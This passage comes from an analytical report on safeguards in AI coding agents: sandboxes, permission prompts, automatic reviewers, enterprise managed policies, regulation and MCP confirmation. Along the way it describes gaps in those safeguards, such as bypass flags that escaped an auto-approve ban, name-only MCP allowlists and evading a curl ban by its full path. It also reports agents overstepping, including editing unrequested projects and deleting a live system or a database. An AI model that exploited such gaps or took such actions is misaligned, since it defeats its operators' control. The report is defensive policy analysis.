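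Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, promotes running agents "in YOLO mode, safely" and argues that a developer who has to approve an agent's actions becomes the bottleneck. Its sandboxes work with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot's command-line agent, so a developer can add isolation that the agent's maker left out or turned off.

All of these companies offer another safeguard in exchange for the prompts. That makes commercial sense if developers resemble Salerno and colleagues' respondents, most of whom were more willing to grant permission inside an isolated environment. When Zed announced the same trade, it described manual approval as tedious but warned that an unrestricted agent can "wreak havoc" on a machine.

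How much sandboxing reduces interruptions is uncertain. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, but only in its internal use. Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things among different users, so their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a count by Trębacz and colleagues of actions that stayed inside Codex's sandbox, but the count doesn't show how many prompts the sandbox prevented.

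Fewer prompts alone would probably not make people careful. If the sandbox cut a session from 60 prompts to about ten, the developer would stay in the range where Anthropic's testers performed best, but even there the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the sandbox's limits. The remaining prompts might get more attention because they are rarer and concern riskier actions, but neither company's figure measures that. In Claude Code, these prompts are also a weak point, since Anthropic notes that a tired user's click can let a command run outside the sandbox.

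Competition on convenience would be more worrying if a loosely guarded agent became popular and its rivals dropped their own safeguards to keep up. OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people can run on their own computers, is an obvious place to look for this. Docker advertises its sandboxes as a practical way to run OpenClaw, so demand for autonomous agents can also create a market for containment. The coding agents Codex, Cursor and Zed all moved to sandboxes that are on by default, which is evidence against a general retreat from safeguards.

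### Stripped out or replaced

Whether convenience removed the safeguards or improved them depends partly on the user. For developers who use Codex, Cursor or Zed with the default settings, operating system limits on what the agent's commands can do have replaced most of the prompts, and these limits are a stronger safeguard.

A Claude Code user who skips all permissions removes the prompts and may not replace them with another safeguard. We can't tell from Anthropic's 25% figure how many of those sessions were unprotected, because some developers run the agent inside their own container. Anthropic also provides a standard container for running Claude Code unattended. Broad allow rules are a clearer case of erosion. Users who set them still see some prompts, so the safeguard may look intact, but the commands that could do the most damage no longer trigger one.

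The change of default in August 2026 moved anyone who had never chosen a mode to the automatic reviewer, which sets aside the broadest allow rules. Users who had chosen to skip permissions were at most asked whether they wanted to switch, and pinned defaults did not change. Anthropic had designed the reviewer mainly for people who skip permissions, so the new default was least likely to reach the group with the most to gain.

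For a typical user who still had prompts, the change was probably an improvement. In the test with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person approved, and people blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. This second result is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

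The replacements also don't do everything a careful person could do with an approval prompt. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. A sandbox around the workspace would have allowed this. An automatic reviewer is supposed to compare the action with the request, but Anthropic's reviewer made its most common mistake in that comparison, by accepting weak evidence of consent.

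The permission prompt is a discouraging example for the race to the top. It spread to several products and was on by default, yet in Claude Code, the product with the best data, many users had stopped reading it or switched it off. Sandboxes and reviewers have better prospects because they save users time, but the pressure for convenience also affects how strict they are. Anthropic, for example, let its reviewer miss more overeager actions so that it would block fewer harmless ones.

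## What enterprise buyers demanded

A developer who is tired of permission prompts can turn them off on her own laptop, but on her employer's, an administrator may be able to stop her. Employers can therefore keep a safeguard in use when individual users would drop it, and they buy enough licences that a maker has good reason to listen to them. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor now all let administrators lock some safeguards on. It is harder to tell how much pressure from buyers contributed to this, because most of the evidence comes from the sellers.

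### From security review to managed policy

In many large companies, a security department must approve a tool before staff can use it. The department reviews the maker's documents, the two companies agree on a contract, administrators configure the product, and security staff monitor its use. Cursor's *Enterprise*, a documentation page for business customers, covers each of these stages. For the review, Cursor offers a SOC 2 Type II certification, based on an outside auditor's report on its security controls. For the contract, business customers get a master services agreement and a data processing agreement, while individuals get the standard online terms.

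Such documents mostly cover how Cursor protects its customers' data. A security department could approve all of them without learning how often a poisoned file can hijack the agent. Cursor's audit log, available only on the Enterprise plan, records sign-ins, changes to user accounts and administrators' actions, but not the commands the agent runs. To track those, a customer needs something else, such as hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work.

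A managed policy changes what the agent may do. In Copilot, an administrator can write one in a file called managed-settings.json:

```json
{
  "permissions": { "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable" },
  "allowedMcpServers": [ { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" } ]
}
```

The first setting turns off the mode in which Copilot runs commands, opens files and fetches web pages without asking. The command-line option --yolo then has no effect, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. The second setting blocks every MCP server whose address doesn't match the list. Copilot downloads the file when a user signs in and refreshes it every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). For the settings it covers, the file overrides the user's choices.

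With this example, Copilot can still run safe commands without manual approval through "assisted permissions", which an administrator has to block with a separate setting. For risky commands, the administrator can use a managed "ask" rule. If the rule covers "git push", Copilot prompts the user every time, even if they approved the same command a minute earlier, so approving it once out of fatigue doesn't grant standing permission.

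Claude Code handles the same problem more bluntly. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a setting that makes Claude Code ignore every permission rule that users or projects have written. Turning it on would cancel the broad allow rules that many users had created for Python and other interpreters.

### Four similar sets of controls

The current documentation of the four products describes much the same powers:

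| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid unrestricted auto-approve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict MCP servers to a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and restrict each server's tools |
| Enforce a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrival | August 2025; MCP lists in October 2025 | By January 2026 | MCP lists from September 2025 (preview); auto-approve ban in June 2026 | Undated |
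| Plan | Team or Enterprise for delivery from Anthropic's console | Business or Enterprise for delivery from OpenAI's cloud | Business or Enterprise | Enterprise |

Administrators can also install the Claude Code and Codex policies directly on employees' machines, and the documentation attaches no plan requirement to that route.

Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) announced controls over tool permissions, file access and MCP servers. Three weeks later, GitHub previewed its first MCP lists in *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025). Anthropic added allow and deny lists for MCP servers to Claude Code in October. GitHub introduced a setting that bans auto-approve company-wide in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). OpenAI was describing enforceable limits for Codex by January 2026,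 though the limits may be older.

The controls have converged, and Claude Code and Copilot even share some of the same wording. Both products read a file called managed-settings.json and use the names disableBypassPermissionsMode, allowedMcpServers, deniedMcpServers and forceRemoteSettingsRefresh. Copilot writes its command rules as Shell(...) but also accepts Claude Code's form, Bash(...), as a "compatibility alias".

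GitHub doesn't say that it copied Anthropic, but two teams are unlikely to have picked so many identical names by chance. The alias suggests that GitHub wanted existing rules to work in Copilot, which helps customers who use both products or want to switch. This is better evidence that one maker adopted another's safety convention than anything in the history of prompts, sandboxes or reviewers. It is also an exception to the lack of a common format for safety settings, though only a partial one, because Codex and Cursor still use their own formats.

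Snowflake, a data-platform company, offers similar controls for its own agent but with a stricter default. Under its *Managed settings (organization policy)*, users of a managed installation can't allow all tool calls at once unless the administrator permits it, whereas in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot the administrator has to choose to block this.

Administrators can also use these controls to loosen protection, for example by making "allow-all" the starting mode for new Copilot sessions. They can also weaken a safeguard by accident when they limit which models staff can use. Cursor's automatic reviewer runs on one of two small models, and Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* warns that blocking both also disables the reviewer in the editor.

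### Gaps in enforcement

Controls with the same label don't always enforce the same thing. In July 2026, according to GitHub, the ban on auto-approve blocked the --yolo flag in Copilot's command-line agent but not --allow-all-tools or --allow-all-paths. Developers could use those two flags to regain much of what the ban was meant to remove. The ban now covers both, according to GitHub's current documentation.

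MCP allowlists had a similar weakness. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025), Copilot checked only the server's name, so an unapproved server could presumably have passed by using an approved name. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enables a server only if both its name and its identity (its web address or the command that starts it) match the allowlist.

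A failed download can also leave an agent running without its policy. Codex continues without the cloud policy if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. Claude Code normally does the same on a machine that has never received the policy, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead, but then a network failure stops developers from working. Installing the policy on each machine avoids the problem, though it doesn't cover sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud.

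Managed command rules also have the same weakness as users' own rules, since both match only a command's text. Anthropic warns administrators that a ban on the download program curl doesn't block it when it is called by its full path, and recommends using the sandbox to restrict network access instead.

### Evidence of what buyers wanted

Vendors say customers asked for these controls. When GitHub (2026) gave the Copilot desktop app its own access policy in July, it cited "several conversations with customers" who wanted to manage each Copilot product separately. That is plausible, but GitHub didn't say how many customers had asked for a separate policy or whether any would have refused the product without one. All four makers' documentation describes what administrators can enforce, but not whether they do.

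Enterprise demand can also include the opposite, a request for fewer approval prompts. In the Cursor forum post *Team Admin specified auto-run whitelist*, someone working in an enterprise asked for administrators to be able to approve a list of commands in advance and allow file deletion inside the project, because the agent kept stalling while it waited for approval. This is only one post, so the request may not be typical.

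*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) has better data, but on a different question. It uses records on tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers to study how they took up Claude Code and Copilot CLI between January 5 and April 29, 2026. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the study estimates they would have without the tools.

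Copilot CLI spread largely through colleagues. An engineer whose direct manager used it had 82% higher odds of trying it. An engineer's odds were roughly three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager used it as when none did. Similar people tend to work together, so imitation may explain only part of this. Colleagues might also pass on their settings, which could spread a habit of skipping prompts, but the study didn't measure settings.

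Murphy-Hill and colleagues list three concerns that follow any rollout: who will adopt the tool, who will keep using it, and whether the extra output justifies the cost. Security isn't among them, and they report nothing about permission modes, security requirements or contract terms. Microsoft may have dealt with security before it gave engineers access, so the omission is weak evidence that it didn't care about it.

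Shortly after the study ended, Microsoft told most engineers that they would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who disclose that they work for Microsoft, don't give a reason. Because Microsoft also owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, the decision can't count as evidence that a buyer rejected a product over its safeguards.

The main evidence that buyers demanded managed policies is vendors' statements and the fact that competing makers all built them. A buyer survey with a published method, or government purchasing rules that name these controls, would be much stronger evidence.

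### Business versions of OpenClaw

The rush to sell safer alternatives to OpenClaw tests more directly whether business demand can restore safeguards that a popular product lacks. OpenClaw gave autonomous agents wide freedom with few guardrails. In March 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reported that several companies were hurrying to offer a similar product that businesses would accept.

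Nvidia introduced NemoClaw, a set of services that it said would make OpenClaw more secure and reliable. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a business version of its Computer agent and presented itself as the more secure choice. Snowflake released Project SnowWork, an autonomous agent for office work. These security claims suggest that business customers cared about more than convenience.

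Anthropic's contribution is harder to classify. Its new feature, Dispatch, let people start Claude Cowork tasks from a phone while the work ran on their own computer. One admirer quoted by Axios called it "OpenClaw for grown-ups". Dispatch made Cowork more convenient, but Cowork already ran its code in a virtual machine. Nvidia, by contrast, was adding security to an agent that was already convenient.

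The evidence consists of announcements and quotations. Axios gives no sales figures and no tests of whether the business versions resisted attacks better, so the evidence shows only that vendors expected security to sell. NemoClaw is also an add-on to OpenClaw, so someone who installs OpenClaw alone doesn't get its protection.

A business can have controls available and still set them incorrectly. Axios cites a Financial Times report about an agent at Amazon Web Services that deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A person had given the agent the wrong permissions.

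### When security teams want to see inside

Enterprise requirements can also work against containment. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops to watch running programs for signs of an attack. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and EDR software outside it can detect only that the virtual machine is running. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their software couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine.

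Isolation stops a hijacked agent from reaching the rest of the laptop, but it also prevents the company's monitoring tools from seeing what the agent does. This is a serious objection for security teams whose compliance rules require them to monitor every device. They might prefer a less isolated agent that they can watch, even if it could do more damage before anyone reacted.

Anthropic's compromise is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is "not the same as live monitoring". Logs can help a company investigate the theft of a file but can't prevent it. Anthropic moved part of Cowork outside the virtual machine to improve reliability, and there is no sign that complaints about endpoint detection and response (EDR) played a part.

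Isolating an agent can also keep it from following the customer's own policy. By default, a Cowork session on an employee's computer follows the Claude Code policy installed on that device. For the strictest isolation, an administrator can require the whole agent to run inside the virtual machine. The device's policy isn't present there, and Cowork doesn't fetch it from Anthropic's console either, so those managed settings no longer apply. The virtual machine still limits which files the agent can reach.

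Better visibility also creates a security risk, because a record of everything a company's agents do is a second place from which an attacker could steal its secrets. Copilot can send a company records of prompts, commands and tool output, but it leaves them out by default, and GitHub warns that these records may contain source code or secrets. OpenAI likewise advises Codex administrators to leave prompts out of the logs unless company policy explicitly allows them.

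### A better default or a separate tier

Enterprise demand seems to have created a separate protected tier. Cursor includes a sandbox in every plan, but only Enterprise administrators can enforce it across an organisation or control auto-run centrally. Of the three options a rival has, managed policies amount to shipping a strict safeguard turned off.

Some makers also set stricter defaults for only some of their customers. Cursor allows community plugins by default on its Teams plan but not on Enterprise. Anthropic turns on Cowork's built-in browser by default for Team and Enterprise customers, but leaves it off for organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

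A lock that users can't override is of little use to someone working alone, who is both the user and the administrator. She needs the safeguard itself to be on, and the main changes there seem to have had causes other than enterprise demand. Codex and Cursor used sandboxes to reduce interruptions. Anthropic left out the Enterprise plan when it made the automatic reviewer Claude Code's default, which would be strange if enterprise demand had been the main reason. Anthropic may have excluded that plan because large customers dislike sudden changes, but that wouldn't mean their demands led to the new default.

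Small companies have more to lose from the split, because they may have an administrator but no Enterprise contract. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, a Cursor customer, William_MacDonald, wanted to prevent agents from running any command that a developer hadn't checked. A Cursor representative replied that each developer could choose "Ask Every Time", but only Enterprise customers could enforce it for everyone. The representative also advised him that the Teams plan was probably still the best fit. William_MacDonald answered that small and medium-sized businesses needed these controls too.

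## What regulators and standards bodies demanded

A law could make companies ship a safeguard turned on for everybody, whereas an administrator can lock it on for one organisation's staff. In the model of a rival's choice, such a law could create part of the penalty that makes an irritating default worth keeping. But the main laws on frontier AI cover other matters, such as what developers publish about their models and which accidents they report. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a safe default in a coding agent, but its product rules don't apply until December 2027.

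### Which laws reach a shipped agent

A company could apparently obey California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in full and still sell a coding agent with no sandbox and no permission prompts. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) describes the two states as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither duty determines an agent's settings.

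The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and products. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most capable ones must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model and mostly don't cover the agent's defaults. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do affect products, because they require that people be able to oversee and stop the system. But these rules cover uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't normally apply to a coding agent. A 2026 amendment also postponed them by a year or more.

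President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers how companies govern themselves, including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might examine an agent's defaults, but a company would not break the law by ignoring the accord.

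| Instrument | Legal force | Date of effect | Does it require a safeguard in a shipped agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | August 2, 2025 | No, it addresses models, documentation and reporting |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products | Yes, but only for high-risk uses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | December 11, 2027; reporting duties from September 11, 2026 | Yes, a secure default configuration |
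| California SB 53 | Binding | January 1, 2026 | No, it addresses frameworks and reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | January 1, 2027 | No, it addresses frameworks and reporting |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 | No, it addresses company governance |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as devices, so it appears to cover a coding agent that people install on their computers. Its first annex requires manufacturers to sell products with "a secure by default configuration". The only exception is for a tailor-made product whose maker and business customer have agreed otherwise. It also requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker can get into a product and to reduce the damage from an incident, which is roughly what a sandbox does.

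The Act doesn't mention sandboxes or agents, though. Each manufacturer applies these requirements based on its own assessment of the product's risks. Anthropic could argue that Claude Code's automatic reviewer makes the default configuration secure enough with the sandbox off, and a regulator might disagree. Until someone tests this, nobody can be sure that the Act requires any particular safeguard in a coding agent.

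A manufacturer that breaks the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act applies only to products on the EU market, and manufacturers can easily maintain separate defaults for different markets, so they might use a stricter default only in the EU.

Government customers could also exert some pressure. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists US procurement requirements among the reasons organisations should expect more compliance demands. A purchasing rule would work like an enterprise contract with a very large buyer.

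### What guidance for agents recommends

The guidance that governments have written specifically for agents is much closer to the safeguards in coding agents, but companies are free to ignore it. The main documents from 2026 are:

- **Singapore, January:** the Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.
- **Six national cyber agencies, May 1:** Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
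- **NIST, identity series:** the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, discussed agents' access rights in NIST's *Back to the Future*. It followed this on October 27 with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises.
- **NIST, NSA and CISA, October 16:** the three agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents while a company trains or tests agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail.

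They all recommend least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs.

| Guidance | Human approval | Least privilege | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | At checkpoints, such as before an action nobody can undo | Limits on the agent's tools and data | Closed environments for risky work such as running code |
| Six cyber agencies | Mandatory for some decisions, and wherever errors are costly | The minimum needed for approved tasks | Separate high-risk agents; limit how far a failure can spread |
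| NIST identity series | When the stakes rise, but without overusing it | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | A sandbox, such as a tight container, for local agents |
| October practices | Leaders accept the risk before a run starts or resumes | Least-privilege access | Single-use infrastructure and a strict list of network destinations |

Least privilege is harder to apply than to recommend, because developers may not know in advance what access an agent will need. To fix a failing test, an agent might need one file or a new package from the internet. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the February paper that began the identity series, asked how anyone can establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable". According to Biometric Update, NIST received more than 600 responses and acknowledges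 that current standards and technology don't fully meet every one of its ten principles. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

The documents differ more on human approval. The six agencies rely on it heavily. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, they want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. NIST's identity specialists are warier because agents that ask too often train users to click "allow" without thinking. They compare this to an attack in which criminals send login notifications until the victim accepts one. The evidence from Claude Code users supports NIST's warning. Outgoing network traffic is so common in software development that requiring approval for all of it would produce many prompts.

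Besides human oversight, the six agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. This is similar to the automatic reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI had released by then. The agencies also advise that systems fail safely by default, with the agent stopping and turning to a person when the situation is uncertain. Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox when the sandbox can't start, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

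Some of the agencies' advice is stricter than any maker of coding agents would accept. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out much commercial programming, because companies usually treat their source code as sensitive. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave milder advice, telling organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. In August, after an incident with an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the strict version for individuals. We have little evidence that the strict advice set the industry's habits, since tens of thousands of developers at Microsoft alone were already using coding agents.

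The October practices are more demanding about containment, but they are written mainly for laboratories. They tell organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to check every barrier before restarting after an incident. They also define a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. (The agencies call it an "SI control incident" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

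Under this definition, an agent that obeys a prompt injection is following instructions, so the injection doesn't count as the main cause of a control incident. The definition therefore excludes the attack that most worries makers of coding agents, although many of the recommended barriers would help against it.

Voluntary practices can still gain some legal weight. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects courts and companies to use the October practices as a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If she is right, a company that ignored them could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. That penalty would depend on someone suing, and no case has yet tested whether courts will use the practices this way.

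### Anthropic's submission to NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began with a request for advice that imposed no duties. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on January 8, asked about approvals for consequential actions, limits on network access, and ways to confine an agent or undo its mistakes. In February NIST added an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which ExecutiveGov describes as promoting industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

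Anthropic (2026) replied on March 9, the last day for comments. Its submission divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness (the program that runs the model in a loop) and the environment in which commands run. Suppose the same hidden instruction fools the same model at two companies, but one keeps the agent in a tight sandbox where it can do little, while the other lets it reach a store of passwords. The model fails identically in both cases, so Anthropic concludes that the harness and environment determine the damage. It warns that security designs which "depend on perfect model behavior will eventually fail".

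Anthropic says that "market incentives are broadly aligned with improved security outcomes", because large enterprises and regulated industries want security guarantees and control over their data before they trust agents with sensitive work. It cites Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, as an example of good practice. Anthropic first released it to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned from them to build safeguards before offering it to all paying users.

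Anthropic says that customers lack a way to compare products because there is no agreed method of measuring how well an agent resists prompt injection. Existing tests tend to evaluate a model alone, under artificial conditions. Realistic assessments are rare because each one takes custom engineering. Anthropic asks the government to support shared evaluations, which it says would encourage "a race to the top by making security improvements legible and comparable". It would also let regulators include expectations about measurement in their rules where appropriate.

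In the submission, Anthropic is much less optimistic about the tools and services that agents connect to. It says the incentive structure there "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that nobody has agreed what counts as secure enough. It describes integrations that pass unchecked text to an agent, settings that grant far more access than a task needs, and careless handling of credentials. It asks NIST to explain what secure defaults look like for tool developers, how a marketplace should vet tools, and what users should be able to expect before they connect an agent.

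Anthropic doesn't want detailed rules for agents. It argues that policy "should not ossify specific design paradigms" while companies are still finding out which designs work. It expects approval prompts to become less useful as agents take hundreds of actions in a session, which will make other kinds of oversight more important. It considers a model's robustness fairly easy to test in a standard way, but says that product controls depend too much on each product and its users for that. If NIST does work on product controls, Anthropic wants it to have the resources to keep up and to explain what product standards would add.

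Other respondents made more concrete requests. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common requests included least privilege, human oversight that varies with risk, and a deterministic enforcement layer, meaning fixed rules that a program applies whatever the model decides. Respondents, including Anthropic, also often asked for standardised evaluation.

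NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that security worries are a barrier to adopting agents. Respondents saw a role for government in implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards. The commercial case for security had broad support, including from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which told NIST that the public and enterprises would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with the deeper security problems.

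### Do Anthropic's positions fit together?

Anthropic says both that the market rewards security and that it rewards shipping fast. Both can be true if they refer to different buyers. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until its security department is satisfied, while a developer connecting a new tool to her agent usually wants it to work immediately. In the model's terms, the share of buyers who require the safeguard (e) is high in the bank's market and low in the developer's.

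However, Anthropic says that customers in regulated sectors can't make informed decisions about risk because they have no standard way to measure it. If so, their demand for security rewards whatever looks secure, including certificates and documents that contain little information about prompt injection. The incentives would align with real security only once good evaluations existed, so "broadly aligned" describes what Anthropic hopes for better than it describes the market of March 2026.

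Whether shared evaluations would start a race to the top depends partly on how the tests are designed. Such evaluations would raise the chance that buyers can verify a safeguard (q), so a company with a weak product would have something to lose. But in the model, raising q led rivals to build the safeguard and still ship it turned off. If an evaluator turned on every available safeguard before testing, a maker could score well with a sandbox that hardly any of its users had running. Testing a fresh installation instead would count only the safeguards that are on by default. Anthropic asks for evaluations that reflect real deployments, which points towards testing fresh installations, but it doesn't say that evaluations should use default settings.

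Anthropic's positions on the four layers are the hardest to reconcile. It argues that the harness and environment matter most when an attack succeeds, but advises NIST to be most cautious about standards for product controls, many of which are in the harness. A reader suspicious of its motives would note that Anthropic does well in tests of the model, the most generic layer, while Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic also asks NIST to tell other developers what secure-by-default means for their tools.

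A more charitable explanation is that security engineers have known for decades how to handle credentials and check untrusted input, so guidance for tool developers can draw on settled practice. How people should supervise an agent is much less settled, and events since March support Anthropic's caution on that point. If NIST had adopted a permission prompt before every command as its standard that spring, the standard would have been out of date by August, when Anthropic replaced prompts with an automatic reviewer for most plans. Going by Anthropic's own tests, the standard would also have kept a weaker safeguard in place.

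But this argument is much weaker for sandboxes. The operating-system features behind them are older than coding agents, and the six agencies, NIST and Singapore all recommend isolation in some form. A standard could say that an agent's commands must not write outside the project or reach unapproved internet addresses unless the user has agreed, and leave each maker to decide how to enforce this. Anthropic's submission calls the environment the layer "where the hard boundaries are set", which supports such a standard more than it counts against one.

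### Whether rules would protect the leader

Rules could also help the companies that already follow them, an objection Provos raises to the law Anthropic has proposed for frontier models. The law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations if their developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to undergo outside evaluations and report regularly, and courts could fine them or pause their future releases.

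Anthropic already employs safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. Provos argues that once the law requires them, an expense that Anthropic chose becomes a barrier to entry for its challengers. The proposal spares small laboratories, but a well-funded newcomer would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. He also notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while the open-weight model GLM 5.2 cost $1.40 and $4.40. He says rules that delayed or excluded cheaper substitutes would protect Anthropic's higher prices, whether its motive was safety, profit or both.

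He objects to a licensing system for models, and his objection doesn't apply to all safeguards for agents. A rule that required a sandbox would give Anthropic no obvious advantage, because the main components come free with the operating system and OpenAI, Cursor and Zed already turn theirs on. But if a rule required an automatic reviewer, a company that rents its models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have to pay a competitor for every review. Compulsory audits would also burden small firms most, since much of the cost is the same however many customers a firm has.

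Provos favours one of the protections that sandboxes provide, blocking outgoing network connections unless someone has allowed them. He also recommends hardware-based logins and control over which programs may run. He analysed 70 security breaches and found that these three measures could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. He presents the measures as an alternative to licensing models and doesn't ask for a law requiring them. But someone could accept his whole case against Anthropic's proposal and still support requiring such measures for agents.

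The usual reply to the objection is that a careful company loses customers to careless ones unless everyone has to meet the same minimum. Anthropic's submission gives an example involving websites rather than coding agents. Companies that manage web traffic can block agents that identify themselves or charge them a fee, while agents that hide their identity get through. Anthropic calls this "a race to the bottom" and asks NIST for identity standards that don't put honest agents at a disadvantage. So it accepts that markets sometimes penalise responsible companies and that a common standard may be the remedy.

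In the earlier numerical example, a law requiring every maker to turn the safeguard on would remove most of the friction loss of 14. It would also stop makers from quietly turning the safeguard off again to win customers, which a voluntary agreement does much less to prevent.

A minimum requirement that binds only some companies could make the careful ones worse off. Anthropic warns that overly restrictive rules could shift business to companies and countries that care less about security. Provos similarly points out that people can download open-weight models from abroad regardless of American law. Anyone can also remove the sandbox from an open-source agent, so a rule about defaults would bind the companies that sell agents but not a determined user.

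It is uncertain how many customers careful companies lose. Codex and Cursor have sandboxes on by default, and there is no public evidence that this has driven away many customers. Claude Code users who disliked permission prompts could turn them off in seconds without switching products. If that is typical, a legal minimum for defaults would do little to help careful companies, because they aren't losing much. It would also burden careless companies fairly little, which weakens the objection that it protects the leader. It would mainly benefit people who install an agent and never open its settings.

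## What spread with the Model Context Protocol and what did not

A technical standard can spread a safety convention from one company to another without a law or a contract. Anthropic designed MCP, and its main rivals adopted it within months. The specification has recommended human approval of tool calls since its first release, but most open-source programs that support MCP will, by default, pass on a call that deletes data without asking anyone.

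### Two places to ask a person

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up some test databases, and the agent has access to an MCP server with a tool that permanently deletes a database. The call goes through these steps:

1. The model chooses the tool, fills in the name of a database and passes the call to the host.
2. The host can stop and show a permission prompt. This is the first point at which a person can refuse.
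3. If the user agrees, or the host doesn't ask, the host sends the call to the server.
4. The server can ask as well, through elicitation. It returns an unfinished result that contains a question, the host shows the question to the user, and the host then repeats the call with the answer attached. This is the second point at which a person can refuse.
5. The server deletes the database.

A server can ask the user a question only if the host supports elicitation, which is optional and which many hosts don't support. On those hosts, the server has to handle the call without the user's answer. It also can't detect whether the host has already asked the user, because the call looks the same either way.

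*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server in the official MCP registry whose tool for deleting databases requests confirmation through elicitation, but goes ahead without it if the host doesn't support elicitation. By default, the coding assistant Cline, the chat application LibreChat and OpenAI's Agents SDK neither show elicitation requests nor prompt the user before MCP calls, so with any of them the server deletes the database without giving anyone a chance to refuse.

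MCP's specification recommends human approval of tool calls but doesn't require it. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation. Under the current rules for tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. The human-in-the-loop sentence was already in the first release, Model Context Protocol (2024), and is still only a recommendation after twenty months of revisions. MCP's general security principles use stronger language, calling for hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the specification acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce them.

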